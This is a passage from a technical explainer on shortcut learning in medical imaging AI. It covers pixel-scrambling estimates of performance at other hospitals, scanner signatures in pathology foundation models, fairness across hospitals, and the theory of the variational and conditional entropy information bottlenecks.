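Developers often have no images from another hospital. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to estimate external performance from the training hospital's data alone. The method assumed that reliable signs of disease depend on how the parts of an image are arranged, while differences in equipment also affect how many pixels are dark or bright.

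Developers begin by training a network in the ordinary way and measuring its internal AUROC, P_source. They then scramble the images by moving every pixel to a random position, using a new arrangement each time the network sees an image. This destroys the anatomy but leaves the number of pixels at each brightness unchanged. Next, they train a fresh network of the same design on scrambled images and measure its AUROC on scrambled test images, P_scrambled. A score of 50% would mean that brightness alone reveals nothing about the diagnosis. The method treats anything above 50% as the contribution of shortcuts and subtracts it from the internal score:

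P_estimate = P_source − (P_scrambled − 50%)

A network trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from Boston, had an internal AUROC of 85%. The scrambled version scored 63%, which is 13 points above chance, so the formula gives 85 − 13 = 72%. The reported estimate is 73% because of rounding. The network scored 73% on CheXpert, which comes from Stanford. The table shows this and other results.

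| Trained on | Tested on | Internal | Scrambled | Estimate | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 85% | 63% | 73% | 73% |
| MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | 85% | 63% | 73% | 76% |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 79% | 57% | 72% | 77% |
| CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | 79% | 57% | 72% | 76% |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | X-rays from a Toronto hospital network | 99% | 80% | 68% | 64% |
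| Diagnostic lung CT scans | CT scans for planning radiotherapy | 95% | 85% | 60% | 66% |
| Heart recordings (ECG), collection PTB-XL | Heart recordings, collection LUDB | 90% | 88% | 52% | 70% |

Across all 13 datasets, which also included lung sounds and discharge summaries, the internal scores were 20 points too high on average and the estimates 4 points too low. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the second figure, but the average size of the error is still only about 5 points. The method is therefore considerably more accurate than the internal score when the drop is large, but it does worse when the drop is small. For the CheXpert network, the internal score was closer to the truth than the estimate, and for heart recordings the estimate was 18 points too low.

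A comparison with locally trained networks suggests why CheXpert was difficult. The CheXpert network scored 77% on MIMIC-CXR, 2 points below its internal score, but the network trained on MIMIC-CXR scored 85% there. If the MIMIC-CXR images are easier to classify, this would have hidden most of the drop in performance from moving to another hospital. The formula cannot account for this because it uses only the original hospital's data.

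AUROCs also need not subtract so neatly. In the invented example of hospitals with round and square tags, the tag alone gives an AUROC of 90% on the pooled data, and a network that weighs both tag and lungs correctly gives about 95%. If scrambling measured the effect of the tag perfectly, the formula would predict 55% elsewhere. But the same network would score 65% at a hospital that assigned the two tags at random, and 80% at one that used only round tags. The formula subtracts the tag's full value even though the lungs would have supplied some of the same information. This may be one reason why 8 of the 11 estimates were too low.

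Ong Ly and colleagues checked whether brightness acts as a shortcut by taking the networks trained on scrambled images and testing them on scrambled external images. The average AUROC was 52%, so almost nothing these networks had learned worked at another hospital. This supports their interpretation, but some of the lost signal could have come from disease. Fluid around the lungs makes an X-ray whiter, and a network that judged fluid by overall whiteness would fail if another scanner produced darker images. Scrambling would also miss a shortcut that depends only on position, such as the raised shoulders that DeGrave and colleagues found in images of COVID-19 patients.

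Adding a second training hospital made little difference in these experiments. Adding CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR raised the score on ChestX-ray14 from 76% to 77%, while adding ChestX-ray14 instead lowered the score on CheXpert from 73% to 69%. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that the network may first recognise which collection an image belongs to and then apply that collection's shortcuts. Zech and colleagues produced the same kind of behaviour by altering disease rates.

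### Scanners and laboratories

A new hospital usually has both different equipment and different patients. Researchers can isolate the effect of the equipment by scanning the same slide on several machines, which keeps the tissue and the correct diagnosis the same. Altering an image artificially has a similar advantage. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, applied eleven realistic disturbances to microscope images and compared twelve pathology foundation models with older convolutional networks. The foundation models were consistently more robust, but the largest were no better than medium-sized ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports controlled staining and scanning experiments with seven models on soft-tissue tumours. Several foundation models were fairly robust to these changes, particularly when the training set included a few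 slides with different staining.

These experiments measure how sensitive a model is to equipment, and that sensitivity can lower accuracy even without a shortcut. A scanner acts as a shortcut only if the model retains some information about it and a classifier built on the model uses that information as a sign of the disease.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined both conditions. A pathology foundation model computes a representation of each small patch of a slide. The team collected 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, with the same number of patches for each available combination. They then found the 50 patches whose representations were most similar to each patch and calculated a robustness index:

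R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches. An index below 1 means that patches with similar representations come from the same medical centre more often than they share a cancer type. A model that grouped patches perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score about 4 on this dataset, because roughly a quarter of the neighbours would still come from the same centre by chance. Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

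The models retained a great deal of information about the medical centre. Simple classifiers identified the centre from Phikon-v2's representations with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. Accuracy with Virchow2's representations was 95.7% for the centre and 78.6% for the cancer type.

To test whether this affected diagnosis, de Jong and colleagues studied a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When the classifier was wrong about breast or colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of them would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, so these errors came from matching patches by centre rather than by cancer type.

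The evidence is weaker for logistic regression, which can learn to disregard parts of the representation. Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the neighbour method misclassified because of their centre. It may also have relied on the centre, but patches with few visible signs of their tissue type would be difficult for both methods.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) developed this work into a public benchmark, PathoROB, in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. It uses a revised robustness index with a maximum of 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to be more robust. It also reports that even correcting the stain colours and the representations together did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres. HealthCapital's *A benchmark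 for trustworthy clinical AI* reports that the medical centre of most patches could still be recovered from every model.

A medical centre's signature could come from its scanner, its stains or its patients. Results from five Dutch hospitals suggest that the scanner matters most, at least for Phikon-v2. Three of the hospitals used the same model of scanner, and the other two each used a different one. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted Phikon-v2's representations in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. The three hospitals with the same scanner formed one cluster, and the other two each formed their own. Differences in staining or patients would probably have separated the three hospitals as well. The researchers also grouped the representations automatically and compared the groups with the known labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect,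 agreement was 0.46 for the hospital and 0.00 for whether the tissue contained cancer.

### Can a model lose the scanner and keep the disease?

de Jong and colleagues doubted that anyone could fully remove the centre's influence after training. The parts of a representation that describe the centre probably overlap with those that describe the disease, and centres also treat different patients. Removing one kind of information could therefore damage the other.

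Filiot and colleagues got more encouraging results by retraining ten foundation models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. In Phikon-v2's representations of the Dutch slides, agreement with the hospital fell to 0.01 and agreement with the presence of cancer rose to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the retraining, so the model had not just learned to ignore their scanners.

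The retrained models also did slightly better on most other tasks. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports similar improvements in the index, but neighbouring TCGA patches belonged to the same class slightly less often.

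These results show that much of the scanner's signature, though not necessarily all of it, can be removed without losing much medical information. The older Phikon model, for example, improved only from 0.01 to 0.24 on the Dutch slides. Filiot and colleagues' performance tests measure how useful the representations are in general, but not directly how much accuracy a classifier loses when it moves from its training hospital to another.

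According to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), the index can hide a vulnerable group of images because it gives one score for the whole dataset. It also leaves out images that lack suitable neighbours, so the scores of two models may be based on different images.

### Patient groups

A classifier can also perform differently for different patients within the same hospital. Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray with very high accuracy, as *Drop the shortcuts* recounts. Radiologists cannot do this nearly as well. This raised the concern that disease classifiers might use race as a shortcut, although Glocker and colleagues' probe experiments show that a network can contain information about race without relying on it.

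Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether disease classifiers use such information, and whether correcting them at one hospital also helps at others. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an X-ray without abnormalities. They measured each network's fairness gap, the difference between two patient groups in the share of sick people the network missed. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

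Yang and colleagues trained probes to recover age, race and sex from the representations of many networks. Networks that contained more demographic information tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was recognising X-rays without abnormalities, and 0.59 for sex when the task was detecting a collapsed lung. This is better evidence than a single successful probe, but a training setting could increase both the demographic information and the gap without one causing the other.

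The team then tried several ways to correct the networks. One method showed the network more examples from under-represented groups, and another, GroupDRO, concentrated training on the group with the worst results. A third, DANN, trained the network to produce representations from which a second network could not identify the patient's group. At the training hospital, GroupDRO and DANN could close the gap between groups. Ordinary networks trained to detect an enlarged heart missed sick patients at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and people aged 80 to 100. The corrected networks had no such difference and a similar AUROC.

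The correction had a drawback, because in recognising X-rays without abnormalities, networks with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger gaps between groups in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For age groups, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85. The same predicted probability could therefore mean different risks for a young patient and an old one, even if the network missed equal shares of sick people in both groups.

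### Why fairness at one hospital may not carry over

Yang and colleagues next tested the networks on five other collections of chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR generally had a high AUROC on the other collections too, but fairness was much less predictable. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, there were five in which networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere, and three in which the correlation was positive but weak. In the other eight, fairness on MIMIC-CXR predicted fairness elsewhere reasonably well. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

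The external gap depends on the original gap and on how much the move affects each group. For groups 1 and 2, Yang and colleagues write it as:

external gap = home gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

One network was trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays without abnormalities. On CheXpert, it wrongly labelled almost equal shares of sick women and sick men as healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, the share rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the network on CheXpert could not have prevented this, because the gap there was already close to zero.

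The formula does not explain why women were affected more. A shortcut involving sex may be the cause, but the women's X-rays may also have differed more between the two hospitals than the men's, or disease rates among women may have changed. Yang and colleagues tested the influence of disease rates separately, by selecting test patients so that every combination of age and race had the same proportion of sick people. This reduced some of the gaps, but significant ones remained, so different disease rates were only part of the explanation. The experiment does not show how much of the rest comes from shortcuts and how much from image quality or labelling.

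### Choosing a network before seeing the new hospital

A developer usually has to choose a network without seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues simulated this decision by first discarding networks whose AUROC on the developer's own data was more than 5% below that of the best ordinary network. They then applied eight rules for choosing among the rest, such as taking the network with the smallest fairness gap on that data, or the one from which a probe recovered the least demographic information.

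They judged each rule in 42 combinations of external collection, diagnosis and patient characteristic. They also calculated how much larger the gap was for the network the rule selected than for the fairest network in each external collection. Choosing the network with the least demographic information gave a smaller average gap than choosing the one that was fairest in the original collection. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes demographic information from the representation, gave the smallest average external gap.

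A likely explanation is that a network can be fair at the original hospital because two errors cancel. Suppose that older patients' X-rays are less clear, so the network misses more of their disease. It could compensate by raising its risk estimate for anyone who looks old, and the fairness gap at that hospital might then be zero. At a hospital with clearer images, the network would still adjust for age and so would treat older and younger patients differently. A network that can barely recognise age would not have learned this adjustment. Yang and colleagues found results consistent with this explanation but did not test it directly.

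Their statistics make the advantage look more certain than it is. They report a P value of about 10⁻⁹³ for choosing networks by demographic information instead of by fairness at the training hospital. A rank test on 42 results cannot produce such a small value, so the calculation presumably used the 1,000 random resamples drawn from them. More resamples would make the P value smaller without adding any evidence. The 42 results are also not independent, because they all involve networks trained on MIMIC-CXR. The external evidence on race comes only from CheXpert, because the other four external collections don't record it.

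Removing demographic information is not always desirable either. Yang and colleagues point out that sex affects the risk of breast cancer, and a classifier that could not use it would lose useful information. Removal makes most sense when the link between a characteristic and the disease comes from local circumstances that may change.

Later work supports some of these findings. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that randomly altering the training images made networks fairer and demographic characteristics harder to detect, the same combination that Yang and colleagues observed. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a vision-language model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients across five chest X-ray collections. The model also encoded more demographic information than radiologists could extract from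 the images.

The model's fairness gaps are unlikely to arise only because some groups' X-rays are harder to read. Radiologists should have had similar difficulty with those X-rays, but their fairness gaps were consistently smaller than the model's. The model might still have seen too few examples from these groups during training, which would lower its accuracy for them even if it used no demographic shortcut.

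## How the variational information bottleneck works

Developers who use a method such as DANN, which Yang and colleagues applied to age, race and sex, have to name the attribute they want to remove and record it for every training image. An information bottleneck requires neither, because it limits the total information a network keeps about an image. This is attractive in medicine, where nobody can list every trace a scanner leaves in a picture.

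In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) defined the relevant information in a signal X as the information it provides about a second variable Y, which the user chooses. In one of their examples, a transcript of speech contains far less information than the recording but preserves the words. It is a good summary for someone who wants the words, but recognising the speaker requires other features of the sound. For a medical classifier, Y is the diagnosis recorded in the training data. By this definition, the metal tag in the invented two-hospital example is more relevant than the lung patch.

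The information bottleneck looks for the code Z that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

In the form above, a larger β means stronger compression. With β at zero there is no reason to discard anything, and with a very large β the best code carries no information about the input. Tishby and colleagues originally put β on the other term, so in their paper a large β means weak compression. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) lists this and other variants of the objective.

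A representation Z cannot contain more information about the label Y than the image X does, so I(Z;Y) is at most I(X;Y). A representation that reaches this limit is sufficient, and it is minimal sufficient if no other sufficient representation keeps less information about the image. In the two-hospital example, only the tag and the lungs help to predict pneumonia, so the minimal sufficient representation keeps both and discards the ribs and the grain of the film. It records which of the four combinations of tag and lungs an image shows, and holds 1.83 bits about the image and 0.64 bits about the diagnosis.

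According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, so the bottleneck uses an adjustable trade-off instead. Tishby and colleagues derived a formula for the best code at each value of the trade-off parameter β. The code depends on an image only through the probability of each label given that image, so two X-rays with the same probability of pneumonia get the same code, however different they look. But the procedure requires a finite list of possible images and the true probability of every combination of image and label, which nobody has for X-rays.

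### Two bounds in place of two unknown quantities

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues made the principle usable for neural networks in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016). Their encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution over codes, p(z|x), instead of a single code.

The first term of the objective, I(Z;Y), is the average of log [p(y|z) / p(y)], where p(y|z) is the true probability of the diagnosis among all images that could have produced the code z. Calculating p(y|z) would require averaging over every possible image and knowing each image's true probability of disease, which the classifier is supposed to learn. So Alemi and colleagues replace p(y|z) with a second network, q(y|z), which predicts the label from the code.

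The replacement is safe because of a property of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL[p‖q] is the average of log (p/q) when p is the true distribution. It measures how far q departs from p and is never negative. Putting q in place of p can therefore only lower the average:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z)

The last term is the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and H(Y) does not depend on the network, so lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on I(Z;Y).

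The second term, I(X;Z), is the average of log [p(z|x) / p(z)]. The difficulty now lies in p(z), the overall distribution of codes, which again requires an average over every possible image. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), called the prior. The same property of the KL divergence gives a bound in the other direction:

I(X;Z) ≤ average over images of KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

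The bound is too high by KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)], so it is exact only if the codes of all images together follow the prior. Combining the two bounds gives the loss of the variational information bottleneck (VIB) for n training images:

(1/n) Σ { average over z of −log q(yᵢ|z) + β KL[p(z|xᵢ) ‖ r(z)] }

### One training step

The code is usually K numbers, each with a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1). For each image, training proceeds as follows.

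1. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the K numbers.
2. The program draws a random number e from the standard normal distribution for each of them and computes z = μ + σe.
3. The classifier reads z and outputs a probability for each label, which gives the cross-entropy.
4. The program calculates the KL charge, which for each number in the code is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), adds up the K charges, multiplies the sum by β and adds the result to the cross-entropy.
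5. Backpropagation works out how each weight in the encoder and classifier affects this total, and the program adjusts the weights to lower it.

In the second step, the random number e does not depend on the network's weights, so backpropagation can pass through μ and σ as it would through any other layer. One draw of e per image is enough for a gradient that is correct on average.

The KL penalty is zero if μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, but z is then pure noise. To transmit any information, the encoder has to move the means for different images apart or reduce the noise, and both increase the penalty.

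### What a hospital tag costs

Suppose the encoder records the tag in a single number, with a mean of +1 for a round tag, −1 for a square one, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The charge is the same for either tag:

½(1² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) = ½(0.25 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats

A nat, the unit of information for natural logarithms, equals 1.44 bits, so the penalty is 1.18 bits. A classifier that treats any positive z as a round tag makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time.

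The code carries about 0.91 bits of information about the tag. The other 0.27 bits of the KL penalty come from the mismatch between the codes, which cluster around +1 and −1, and the prior, which has a single peak at 0.

Keeping the tag lowers the training loss if it reduces cross-entropy by more than β times the KL penalty for encoding it. Even through this noisy code, the tag lowers the average cross-entropy by at least 0.33 nats, compared with 0.37 for a perfect copy. Alemi and colleagues got their best accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, with β = 0.01. At that setting, the penalty for the tag would add only 0.008 nats to the loss, about a fortieth of the reduction in cross-entropy. Their network kept about 45 bits per photograph, enough to encode dozens of two-valued tags.

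A shortcut can therefore fit in a very narrow channel. The same code could carry the lung patch instead of the tag with the same KL penalty, so the KL term itself does not favour the disease over the tag.

### Choices that determine how much gets through

The most important setting is β. When Alemi and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, errors rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01, at which point the code held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. A yes-or-no diagnosis needs at most 1 bit, so a medical classifier might still work under much stronger compression. Developers commonly choose settings like this by measuring accuracy on held-out images. If those images come from the training hospitals, this method favours networks that keep the tag.

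The size of the code, K, does not alone determine how much information the code holds. Alemi and colleagues used 256 numbers for digits, 1,024 for ImageNet, and two when they wanted to plot the codes. The 1,024 numbers held more than 10,000 bits per photograph with β = 0, but only about 45 with β = 0.01. An encoder can switch off an unneeded number without adding to the penalty, by setting its mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A single number with very little noise can also carry a lot of information.

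Any prior gives a valid upper bound on the information in the codes, but the bound overstates that information when the prior fits the codes poorly. The standard normal is popular mainly because it makes the bound easy to calculate, and Alemi and colleagues suggested trying more flexible priors.

The prior can also describe which parts of an image to keep, rather than a list of numbers. *Task-specific Fine-tuning via Variational Information Bottleneck* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to microscope slides, each cut into more than 10,000 small patches. The encoder gives every patch a probability of staying in the slide's representation, and the prior is a weighted coin toss. This reduces a slide to fewer than 1,000 patches, few enough to retrain the image network on them. Because this bottleneck selects places in an image, it could leave out a patch with an ink mark, but a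 laboratory's stain colours every patch and would probably remain in the ones the model kept.

The bottleneck's placement also matters, because it limits only the information that passes through it. For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues ran each photograph through an existing network with fixed weights and placed the bottleneck after its 1,536 output features. In a medical model built this way, the fixed layers would still contain the hospital's signature, so a probe could find it there even if the bottleneck removed it from later layers. A connection that bypassed the bottleneck would carry information without this limit.

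Finally, developers must decide whether to keep the noise when they use the model. Alemi and colleagues made predictions from a single draw of z, from the average of 12 draws, or from the means alone with σ set to zero. In their tests with manipulated images, switching the noise off made no noticeable difference. Switching it off is also appealing in a clinic, because the same X-ray then gets the same answer every time.

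But the KL penalty measures the information in the noisy code. Without noise, the tag in the example above comes through without errors, and small differences between the means, which the noise had hidden, become readable. The mutual information between a continuous image and a continuous, noise-free code can be infinite. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, therefore recommend adding noise to the code or rounding it when measuring mutual information.

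### A bound for the training hospitals

Training lowers the average KL divergence over the training images but does not limit the divergence for images from elsewhere. If a new hospital's triangular tag led the encoder to output a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence would be 12.8 nats, or about 18 bits.

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) reports, from earlier work by Alemi's group, that an unusually high KL term can indicate an unfamiliar image. This might flag the triangular tag. It would not reveal that hospitals A and B had exchanged patients, because every combination of tag and lungs already occurred in training. The exchange changes the diagnosis that goes with each combination, but not its KL term.

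The best-known theoretical argument for compression has the same restriction. Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2021), in *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers*, proved that, with high probability, the gap between a network's cross-entropy on its n training images and its expected cross-entropy on new ones is at most of the order of

√I(X;Z) × log(n) / √n

A smaller I(X;Z) gives a tighter guarantee against overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of its training images. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the training images. The tag rule is not overfitted in this sense, since it is also right for 90% of new patients at A and B.

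### A budget that holds for every image

Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*, designed a bottleneck whose limit on information does not depend on the training data. Their model detects anomalies by learning to reconstruct normal medical images and flagging images it reconstructs badly. If too much information passes from the encoder to the decoder, the model copies the image, including any lesions.

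The model squeezes each of the 32,768 numbers in its code into the range from 0 to 1 and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. A setting called ε fixes the scale of the noise at 1/ε. A VIB encoder can move its means as far apart as it likes and shrink its noise, as long as the improvement in the loss outweighs the charge. This encoder can do neither. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, and the noise has a variance of 2/ε². For a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so subtracting the entropy of the noise gives a limit on what each number can carry:

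½ ln(2πe(¼ + 2/ε²)) − ln(2e/ε) nats

At ε = 10, the limit is 1.98 bits per number and about 65,000 bits in total, half the size of the uncompressed 128-by-128-pixel image. The proof makes no assumption about the images, so the limit also holds for images from a new hospital. The limit covers the whole model because every connection from encoder to decoder passes through the noise, including the skip connections that carry fine detail.

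Hanaoka and colleagues keep the noise on when they use the model, and they average eight passes, which together can carry up to eight times the information budget for one pass. Likewise, a VIB classifier that averages 12 draws can use up to 12 times the budget for one draw. Across seven medical datasets, the mean AUROC was 82.8% with noise and 81.7% without it, so keeping the noise, which the guarantee requires, did not reduce performance.

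The limit applies to the amount of information, not its content. At ε = 10, one of the 32,768 numbers could transmit a two-valued hospital tag with an error of 0.34%. Even the tightest limit the team tested allowed about 3,700 bits per image. The model also learns without diagnoses, so its results don't show whether a classifier with such a limit would rely on the tag.

### Charging only for what the label does not explain

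The two terms of the information bottleneck partly work against each other. Any information about the label is also information about the image, so the objective rewards it in one term and penalises it in the other. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck separates the two by charging only for the information about the image that the label does not already account for:

I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

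The method minimises I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Z;Y). In practice, it replaces VIB's single prior r(z) with a learned distribution for each label, b(z|y), and penalises the difference between p(z|x) and b(z|y). The codes of pneumonia patients can then form one cluster and those of healthy patients another, with no penalty for the distance between the clusters.

Fischer's penalty is easier to interpret because it measures only surplus detail, whereas a VIB penalty of 1 bit could consist entirely of information about the diagnosis or entirely of surplus. His ideal is a representation with no surplus, for which I(X;Y), I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are equal. Such a representation exists only if the image determines the label with certainty. In the two-hospital example the image does not, and the minimal sufficient representation has a surplus of about 1.19 bits.

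As exact objectives, the two bottlenecks are equivalent when γ = 1/β − 1, so they have the same ideal code, but they differ in how closely a trained network can approach it. A perfect copy of the tag counts as 1 bit in the original version's penalty but only 0.47 bits in Fischer's, because the label already predicts much of the tag. The reward for keeping the tag changes to match the penalty.

Fischer hypothesises that networks fail on unusual data because they retain too much information about their training data. In a robust model, he looks for accuracy on held-out images, resistance to deliberately manipulated ones, and the ability to detect images unlike those in training. He does not include correct predictions after a cue has changed its meaning. His hypothesis also fits the tag rule poorly, since a network that reads only the tag retains very little information.

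### When the image determines the label

Kolchinsky and colleagues found that β can lose its role as a dial. Suppose each image has exactly one correct label. The information that Z has about the label can never exceed the information it has about the image, so for any β between 0 and 1

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

A code that copies the label reaches this maximum for every β in that range. In theory, then, raising β has no effect until it exceeds 1, when the best code abruptly becomes empty.

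The team saw this pattern when they trained networks on handwritten digits. As soon as β rose above zero, the codes contracted into ten compact clusters, one for each digit, which remained until β reached about 0.45 and they all merged into one. Penalising the square of I(X;Z) produced intermediate solutions, but these were not especially meaningful. In one, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared a third. Repeated runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently.

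Medical labels are less certain than digit labels, since two radiologists can disagree about the same X-ray. But a training set normally contains each X-ray once, with one label, so the image determines the label within that set. Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that labels with only a little uncertainty cause nearly the same problem. VIB networks can still respond gradually to β, as Alemi and colleagues observed on ImageNet, probably because a noisy code with a normal prior cannot copy the label exactly.

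A code that copies the label some of the time and is blank otherwise can be optimal. It scores as well on both mutual informations as an optimal code that carefully summarizes the image, so a good score does not show that the code describes anything medically useful.

This matters most for datasets in which source and diagnosis coincide, like those that DeGrave and colleagues audited. A code that records the source is then identical to one that records the diagnosis on every training image, so no value of β can select one over the other.

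## Theory: what compression does to a shortcut

In an invented dataset, half of the patients have a disease. A hospital tag in the corner of each image agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time, and a faint sign in the lungs agrees with it 90% of the time. Among patients with the same diagnosis, errors in the tag and the sign are independent. The table shows how much information a code Z holds if it copies the sign, the tag, both or neither.

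| What the code keeps | Bits about the image, I(X;Z) | Bits about the diagnosis, I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sign | 1 | 0.531 |
| Tag | 1 | 0.714 |
| Both | 1.584 | 0.829 |

The information bottleneck scores each code by I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). Adding the sign to a code that already contains the tag adds 0.115 bits of information about the diagnosis and 0.584 bits about the image. This improves the score only if β is below 0.115/0.584, or 0.197. For β between 0.197 and 0.714, the tag alone is the best of the four codes, and above 0.714 the empty code is best. The sign alone is never the best code, because it carries as much information about the image as the tag does but less about the diagnosis.

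Suppose a new hospital assigns its tags at random. A classifier that kept only the tag drops from 95% accuracy to 50%. A classifier that kept both cues also drops to 50%, because it follows the tag whenever the two conflict. But it still uses the sign to rank patients who have the same tag, so its AUROC is 70%, compared with 50% for the tag-only classifier. Its code also contains the sign, so the new hospital could retrain the final layer and reach 90% accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 removes the sign from the code but keeps the tag, so retraining the final layer could no longer reach that accuracy.

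If the strengths are reversed, so that the sign agrees 95% of the time and the tag 90%, any β between 0.197 and 0.714 removes the tag and keeps the sign. Accuracy at the new hospital is 95% with or without compression, because even the uncompressed classifier relied on the sign whenever the two cues conflicted. Compression does improve the predicted probabilities. The uncompressed classifier is too confident when a random tag happens to agree with the sign, and removing the tag lowers average cross-entropy at the new hospital from 0.50 to 0.29 bits.

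### What a single bit can hold

The number of bits a code keeps depends little on how complicated a pattern looks, because an encoder can merge many details into one. Suppose a hospital group has twenty equally busy scanners, ten in wards where 95% of patients have the disease and ten in clinics where 5% do. Identifying the scanner takes 4.3 bits. Recording only "high prevalence" or "low prevalence" takes 1 bit and predicts the diagnosis as well as knowing the scanner does. The bottleneck favors this merging because its ideal code gives the same representation to all images with the same probability of disease. Compression would then remove most of the information about the scanner without weakening the shortcut.

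Merging can even preserve a shortcut that is weaker than the disease sign. Suppose the sign agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time and two separate tags each agree 90% of the time, all with independent errors. A code that records the majority vote of the three uses 1 bit, is right for 98.1% of patients and carries 0.864 bits about the diagnosis. A code that records only the sign also uses 1 bit but carries only 0.714 bits. If both tags become random, the majority vote is right for only 72.5% of patients, compared with 95% for the sign.

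### Conditions under which compression removes a shortcut

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) got a more favourable result in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* when they combined compression with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. IRM needs training data from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment.

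Ahuja and colleagues define two methods. IB-ERM picks the classifier whose output has the lowest entropy among those with average training error below a chosen limit. IB-IRM does the same but considers only classifiers that also meet IRM's requirement. The entropy of a code without noise equals the information the code keeps about the image, so lowering the entropy compresses the code.

Their theory describes a simple linear world:

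Y = 1[w · Z_inv ≥ 0] ⊕ N

X = S(Z_inv, Z_spu)

Here Z_inv stands for the invariant features, which in a medical image would be the disease signs, and Z_spu stands for the spurious ones, such as the tag. The label is 1 if a weighted sum of the disease signs is at least zero. The noise N then flips the label with a fixed probability q, below one half, regardless of the image. An invertible linear map S mixes all the features into the image X. A classifier succeeds if its error is no higher than q in every environment where the rule linking disease signs to labels still holds.

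In this setting, once the disease signs are known, nothing else in the image helps to predict the label. The invented dataset with a 95% tag and a 90% sign does not meet this condition, because its tag adds information even when the sign is known.

A two-feature example illustrates the idea behind the proof. The sign now determines the label without error, and the tag agrees with the sign 90% of the time. Keeping only the sign takes 1 bit and allows perfect predictions. Keeping only the tag also takes 1 bit but causes 10% errors. Keeping both allows perfect predictions but takes 1.47 bits. Of these options, only the first combines zero errors with low entropy.

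ERM has no such preference. Any linear classifier that gives the sign more weight than the tag makes no training errors, so ERM may return one that uses both. IRM doesn't help either, because a classifier that makes no errors at any hospital is already optimal at every hospital. Adding more hospitals doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

For the general case, Ahuja and colleagues assume that the spurious features are a noisy linear copy of the disease signs, Z_spu = A Z_inv + W, where W is bounded, continuous noise with mean zero. The output of any linear classifier is then

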